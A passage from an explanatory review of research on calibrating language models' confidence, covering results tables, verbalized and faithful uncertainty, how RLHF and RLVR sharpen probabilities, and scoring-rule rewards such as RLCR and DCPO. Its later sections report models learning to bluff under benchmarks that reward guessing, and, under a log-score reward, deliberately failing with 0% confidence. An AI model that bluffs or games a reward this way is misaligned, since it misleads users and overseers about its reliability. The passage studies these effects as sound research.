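| Jeopardy | 0.641 / 0.359 | 0.625 / 0.162 | 0.657 / 0.088 | 0.780 / 0.207 |
| SciQ | 0.561 / 0.439 | 0.549 / 0.313 | 0.569 / 0.213 | 0.685 / 0.304 |
| BioASQ | 0.380 / 0.620 | 0.385 / 0.389 | 0.389 / 0.342 | 0.623 / 0.356 |
| Biographies | 0.399 / 0.601 | 0.445 / 0.301 | 0.468 / 0.266 | 0.760 / 0.210 |

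The large advantage over factuality training comes partly from the evaluation's set-up. The factuality-trained model doesn't write confidence statements, so the evaluation sets its confidence at 100% and its ECE equals its error rate. Almost any sensible hedging would give a lower ECE. The comparison between the two calibrated versions is more informative. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE in all five tests, and accuracy rose as well, though barely on BioASQ.

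The final model's calibration only partly carried over to new subjects. Its ECE was about three times as high on BioASQ as on TriviaQA, and its accuracy fell from 65% on TriviaQA to 39% on BioASQ. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts its average confidence at about 75% on TriviaQA and 73% on BioASQ. The model therefore seems to have lowered its confidence very little on the harder material.

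Human readers gave similar results on about 1,000 TriviaQA questions. ECE was 0.404 for factuality training, 0.163 after training on the summaries and 0.116 after reinforcement learning. But the team dropped five crowdworkers whose judgements agreed poorly with Claude's, which accounts for some of the match between human and simulated readers. The instructions also told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, which people rarely do outside an experiment.

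GPT-4 did better when its prompt included eight example summaries, with an ECE of 0.119 on TriviaQA, 0.130 on Jeopardy, 0.225 on SciQ and 0.281 on BioASQ. The 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched or beat GPT-4's calibration on three of the four question sets, despite having far less factual knowledge. Sampling also did well on TriviaQA without any fine-tuning. When the prompted Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs at test time and Claude summarised them, ECE was 0.112, almost as low as after training. On SciQ it was 0.295, well above the trained model's 0.213.

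The accuracy gain on biographies needs some caution because Band and colleagues attribute the calibrated models' advantage partly to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. For example, a paragraph that credits an engineer with significant contributions to the car industry is less likely to contain an error than one that names his employers and dates.

The experiment also doesn't repair a model that has been through RLHF, since training began with a pre-trained one. The reward depends on only one question per paragraph, so the other claims get no direct feedback.

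### Calibrated wording and faithful wording

Another goal is for confidence statements to match the model's own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matches the facts. For each claim in an answer, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares the probability a reader would infer from the wording with the share of 20 fresh answers from the model that don't contradict the claim. It defines the answer's faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between the two.

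Suppose a model has absorbed a conspiracy theory from its training data and repeats it in every sample. A faithful answer would state the theory flatly, while a calibrated one would hedge it. Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness partly because a model may be unable to tell which of its claims are true. It could then be calibrated only by hedging every claim equally, which wouldn't help anyone. But faithfully stating a confident error misleads a reader who needs the facts. Band and colleagues train for faithfulness in the first stage, then use the correct answers in the second to move the model towards calibration.

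Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed. The team's summary measure gives equal weight to every level of sampled confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for hedging, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70.

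A model that worded every answer as a 50–50 guess would score 0.75 on this measure, higher than any model in the study, although its wording would carry no information. The weak correlation the team found between wording and sampled confidence is better evidence of unfaithfulness than these scores. The same caution applies to the scores of 0.5 to 0.7 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports for this year's leading models.

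Training can target faithfulness directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own answers, with hedges inserted according to how consistently it gives them. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give each sentence a confidence score, which a second model rewrites as a hedge. Users can ask for a different style of hedging without new training. The reward also includes terms for accuracy and calibration to the facts, because training for faithfulness alone can damage both.

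The method adds a bonus for accurate self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its sentences contain faithful numbers, and training gives more weight to faithful answers when the prediction is close. The weight is 2 − (predicted share − actual share)². A model that predicts 50% when the true share is 80% still gets a weight of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction, so moderate errors make little difference. The paper nevertheless reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy.

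### Confidence for each sentence or claim

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They started from finished chat models, so their work is closer to repairing an existing model's calibration. One version used GRPO with a log-score reward for matching a fact-checker's verdict on the sentence. Another used DPO on pairs of texts that differed only in their scores. The preferred text had the fact-checker's scores, and the rejected text had random wrong ones.

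The table shows Llama 3's results on biographies, which were not part of its training. Rank correlation measures whether truer sentences received higher confidence, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation. The paper's version of ECE allows for partly true sentences, so its values can't be compared with those of Band and colleagues.

| Training | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 0.241 | 0.012 |
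| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.261 | 0.589 |
| GRPO | 0.111 | 0.687 |
| DPO | 0.061 | 0.674 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model most of the ordering but left its confidence too far from its actual accuracy, and GRPO and DPO corrected much of that mismatch. Ordering improved far more than it did with PPO-M or PPO-C, probably because the training signal came from fact-checking rather than human preferences. Zhang and colleagues left Band and colleagues' method out of their comparison because it expresses confidence in ordinary language, which is hard to score automatically.

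Training for accuracy and calibration together has proved harder in long answers. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B list its claims with a confidence score for each. They first tried GRPO with a reward that gave a point for each correct claim plus a Brier term. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, although roughly one claim in six was wrong.

The Brier score is proper, so this reward did not encourage exaggerated confidence. Liu and Wang blame a weak training signal. GRPO compares whole answers to the same prompt, which differ in both their claims and their confidence, so the comparison depends mostly on the number of correct claims. GRPO also did poorly when they used it for calibration alone. Zhang and colleagues had more success with GRPO, but they used a log score and rated sentences rather than separate claims, so GRPO may not be the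 only cause of the poor results.

Liu and Wang trained the two skills separately. They used DPO on pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence, then GRPO to improve accuracy, with the confidence scores excluded from the update. On FactBench, a set of factual requests, AUROC reached 0.667, compared with 0.620 for the best comparable run of the joint reward and 0.541 for the original model. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE was worse, at 0.189 compared with 0.124 when they read the original model's confidence from its token probabilities, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676.

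## Whether training on rewards must cost calibration

Training on rewards might push answer probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and it might make the confidence a model states in its text less accurate. These problems can have different causes, so whether each is unavoidable is a separate question. The evidence comes from two kinds of training, RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is the standard way to train reasoning models. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

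### Why answer probabilities sharpen

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective (average reward minus λ times the KL penalty) has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the objective equals λ log *Z*(*x*) − λ KL(π‖π\*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is highest when π = π\*.

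Suppose a model gives two answers to a certain kind of question with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and each is right that often. Under RLVR, the average reward for each answer is its chance of being right. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer against the second by *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. This raises the first answer's probability to 99.2%, though it is still right only 70% of the time.

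This raises the average reward. When answers are sampled, the original model is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and the trained model is right 69.7% of the time. The probabilities no longer forecast which answer is right. They only determine how often the model gives each answer, and it does best by nearly always giving the better one. A stronger penalty of λ = 1 would hold the first answer's probability at 77.7%, while no penalty would let it reach 100%. Several of the RLVR experiments below used no penalty.

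Training on rewards therefore inevitably sharpens the model's probabilities somewhat whenever the likelier answers also earn more reward, but the original probabilities may still be recoverable. Temperature scaling with β = 0.175 turns the 99.2% back into 70%. For questions where the favoured answer started at 60% or 90%, with rewards to match, the same β gives 60.4% and 85.6%, so a single value of β corrects most of the miscalibration.

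Rescaling can't restore the order of the answers once training has changed it. If a reward model scored the second answer 0.2 higher than the first, perhaps because it sounded more assured, training would lower the first answer's probability from 70% to 24%, and no positive β would raise it back above 50%. Rescaling also can't help if every favoured answer has reached 100%, because the probabilities then no longer differ between easy and hard questions.

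Pre-training has a safeguard against miscalibration that reward training lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model gives this group too much or too little total probability, multiplying each output's probability by a common factor slightly below or above 1 lowers the pre-training loss. A model that has minimized the loss should therefore not have this error.

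Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, so it should be able to repair a sharpened model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tried this in *Know When You're Wrong* on Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with GRPO. Fine-tuning on seven tasks lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Rescaling could not have raised AUROC this way. However, the test covered the same seven tasks, so the result doesn't show that the repair carries over to other tasks.

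### Preference training and the accuracy threshold

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the overconfidence of models trained with RLHF or DPO to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the trained model tends to favour it by much more than 70 to 30. The team argues that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

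In one analysis, accuracy and calibration conflict only under certain conditions. Let ACC\* be the accuracy of the best model that has an ECE of zero. Below this threshold, in the "calibratable regime", a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error must remain. For any accuracy ACC, there is provably a model whose ECE is at most 2|ACC\* − ACC|. If the threshold were 60%, for instance, some model with 55% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.10 or less, though a badly trained model with the same accuracy could have a higher ECE.

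They repair calibration by fine-tuning the finished model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. The table gives ECE first on held-out questions from the same datasets, then on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they did not train on.

| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
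| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On the familiar datasets, fine-tuning lowered ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. It beat temperature scaling for every model on those datasets, but clearly beat it for only two of the four on ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling also did better on the familiar datasets when the team measured calibration over all four options instead of only the chosen one.

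For OLMo 2, the fitted temperature barely helped on ARC-Challenge. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this dependence on the dataset the method's main weakness. They propose training the model so that one adjustment works for many datasets.

Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but it had no RLHF. The other three models were trained with DPO, so these results provide little evidence about RLHF with a separate reward model.

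The threshold is also less informative than it looks. No model above ACC\* can be perfectly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated one would raise the threshold. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold moves as models improve and that nobody yet knows how to determine it for a given architecture. In practice, when they manage to calibrate a model, they conclude that it was below the threshold.

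A model can have both high accuracy and a low ECE. A model that is right 83% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it assigned 83% probability to its chosen letter on every question. A more intensive version of the team's fine-tuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, reached 83% to 85% accuracy on three of the models, with ECEs of 0.09 to 0.10. Rescaling might have lowered those ECEs further.

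### Answer probabilities under RLVR

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples from each of two tasks, common-sense questions and content moderation, using GRPO for RLVR. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but largely because accuracy rose. On CommonsenseQA, the 8B model's accuracy went from 80.5% to 83.8% and its ECE from 0.168 to 0.148. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 97% to 99%. Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower accuracy of 81.3% but a much better ECE of 0.060.

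The comparison is complicated because the fine-tuned models gave a letter immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the final letter, but by the time a reasoning model writes that letter, its reasoning has usually settled the choice. A model could conclude A in seven attempts out of ten and B in the other three, yet assign 99% probability to its chosen letter every time. Repeated sampling would reveal this uncertainty, but the letter's probability doesn't. The starting models were also already highly overconfident, so the experiment shows that RLVR failed to repair the overconfidence, but doesn't show that RLVR caused it.

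In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that calibration got worse as they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its ECE due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

They also prove that, unless training includes a term that rewards variety, a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They claim that every optimum has this form, but spreading the probability over several correct responses earns just as much. In any case, 100% is the right confidence for a question that the model always answers correctly. Calibration suffers when that certainty carries over to questions the model gets wrong, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

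In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) give a proof about AUROC, not ECE. They measure the model's confidence in a response by its average log-probability per token, and compare right and wrong responses to the same question. If *t* is the confidence in the right response minus the confidence in the wrong one, GRPO's update amounts to minimizing the average of −*t*.

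This loss keeps falling as leads widen, even when the order is already correct. Three pairs with leads of 1, 1 and 1 have a perfect AUROC and an average loss of −1. Leads of 5, 5 and −1 have an AUROC of 0.67 but a lower average loss of −3. GRPO therefore isn't guaranteed to improve AUROC. AUROC fell in the team's training runs, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

Their alternative, CAPO, uses log(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>), where τ is a constant that sets how quickly the loss levels off once the right response is well ahead. With τ = 1, this loss is lower for the first set of leads. CAPO improved calibration by up to 15% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. Both methods train on the same checked answers, so the damage to AUROC depends at least partly on how the algorithm uses them.

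### Grading that rewards guessing

Stated confidence poses a different problem, because the RLVR reward doesn't depend on it. Kalai and colleagues describe a related gap in benchmarks. Most, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. They argue that developers who optimize models for such tests teach them to bluff.

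"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t*, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for not answering, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 90%.

This argument explains why a model might answer when it should abstain, but not why it would claim to be 95% sure, since a guess labelled "30% sure" would get the same mark. Tan and colleagues prove that the same holds in training, where a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness alone gives no incentive for or against honest confidence. Even so, models trained on that reward were generally the most overconfident in their experiments. One plausible reason is that stated confidence stays at the high level earlier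 training produced, because the reward gives no incentive to change it. RLHF differs because its reward models often give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, a bias that PPO-M and PPO-C are meant to correct.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

If the trouble with RLVR is a missing incentive, adding one should help. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and subtract its Brier score from the correctness reward:

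$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

One might worry that a model could earn more by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, but the expected reward rules this out. Subtracting the expected Brier score from *p*, the answer's chance of being right, gives

$$p-(p-q)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(p-q)^2.$$

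The expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting the probability that it is right as its confidence.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pre-trained model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. They also tested a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last two columns show averages across six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

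| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA and raised it on the other datasets, though the model became more confident in both cases. The trained model's ECE matches its error rate in both settings, so it was stating close to 100% confidence on almost everything, compared with an average of about 93% for the pre-trained model. On HotpotQA, the large gain in accuracy outweighed the extra confidence. Accuracy hardly changed on the other datasets, so the extra confidence increased ECE.

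RLVR doesn't always raise ECE outside the training domain. When the team repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.48 for OLMo 2 and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3. RLCR lowered it to 0.20 and 0.17, respectively.

RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, though it is about half that of the pre-trained model.

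The Brier reward is closely related to the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scheme over many thresholds gives a reward that is highest when the model answers as well as it can and states its confidence honestly. If a threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), the average equals RLCR's reward. In effect, the model takes an exam with a hidden threshold, and its answer counts only if its stated confidence is above that threshold.

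### When a proper score damages accuracy

Using a proper scoring rule isn't enough to protect accuracy. With the log score in place of the Brier score, an honest model earns

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 when the model reports 0% confidence, while a coin-flip answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model therefore does better to fail on purpose than to try, unless its chance of success is above about 65%.

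In a simple guessing game, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy. On HotpotQA, training with the log score didn't cause this collapse, and the model's accuracy was 59.5%.

Tan and colleagues found the problem on ordinary datasets too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Replacing a plain correctness reward with the log score lowered accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Doubling the weight of the Brier score had the same effect on DeepMath, because attempting an answer then raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is above 50%. Reducing the log score's weight to about a fifth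 kept accuracy close to that of the correctness reward.

The log score works for Band and colleagues' long texts because they apply it to the probability a reader assigns to the true answer. A deliberately wrong text would lower that probability, and with it the score.

Even a well-designed reward may be hard to train on. Ma and colleagues found that models trained with RLCR were less accurate on AIME 2024 than models trained with ordinary GRPO. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the updates that would improve its accuracy conflict with those that would improve its calibration. Their proof treats confidence as an average over the model's possible responses, so training for calibration lowers it by making confident responses rarer. Confident responses are also more often right, so accuracy falls.

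Accuracy and calibration need not conflict if training can change the stated confidence without changing the answer. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence statement separately and applies each reward only to its own part of the text. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and lowered ECE from the starting model's 0.435 to 0.128.

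Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation by training only the uncertainty analysis and confidence statement of the finished RLVR model. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point because its responses had become less varied.
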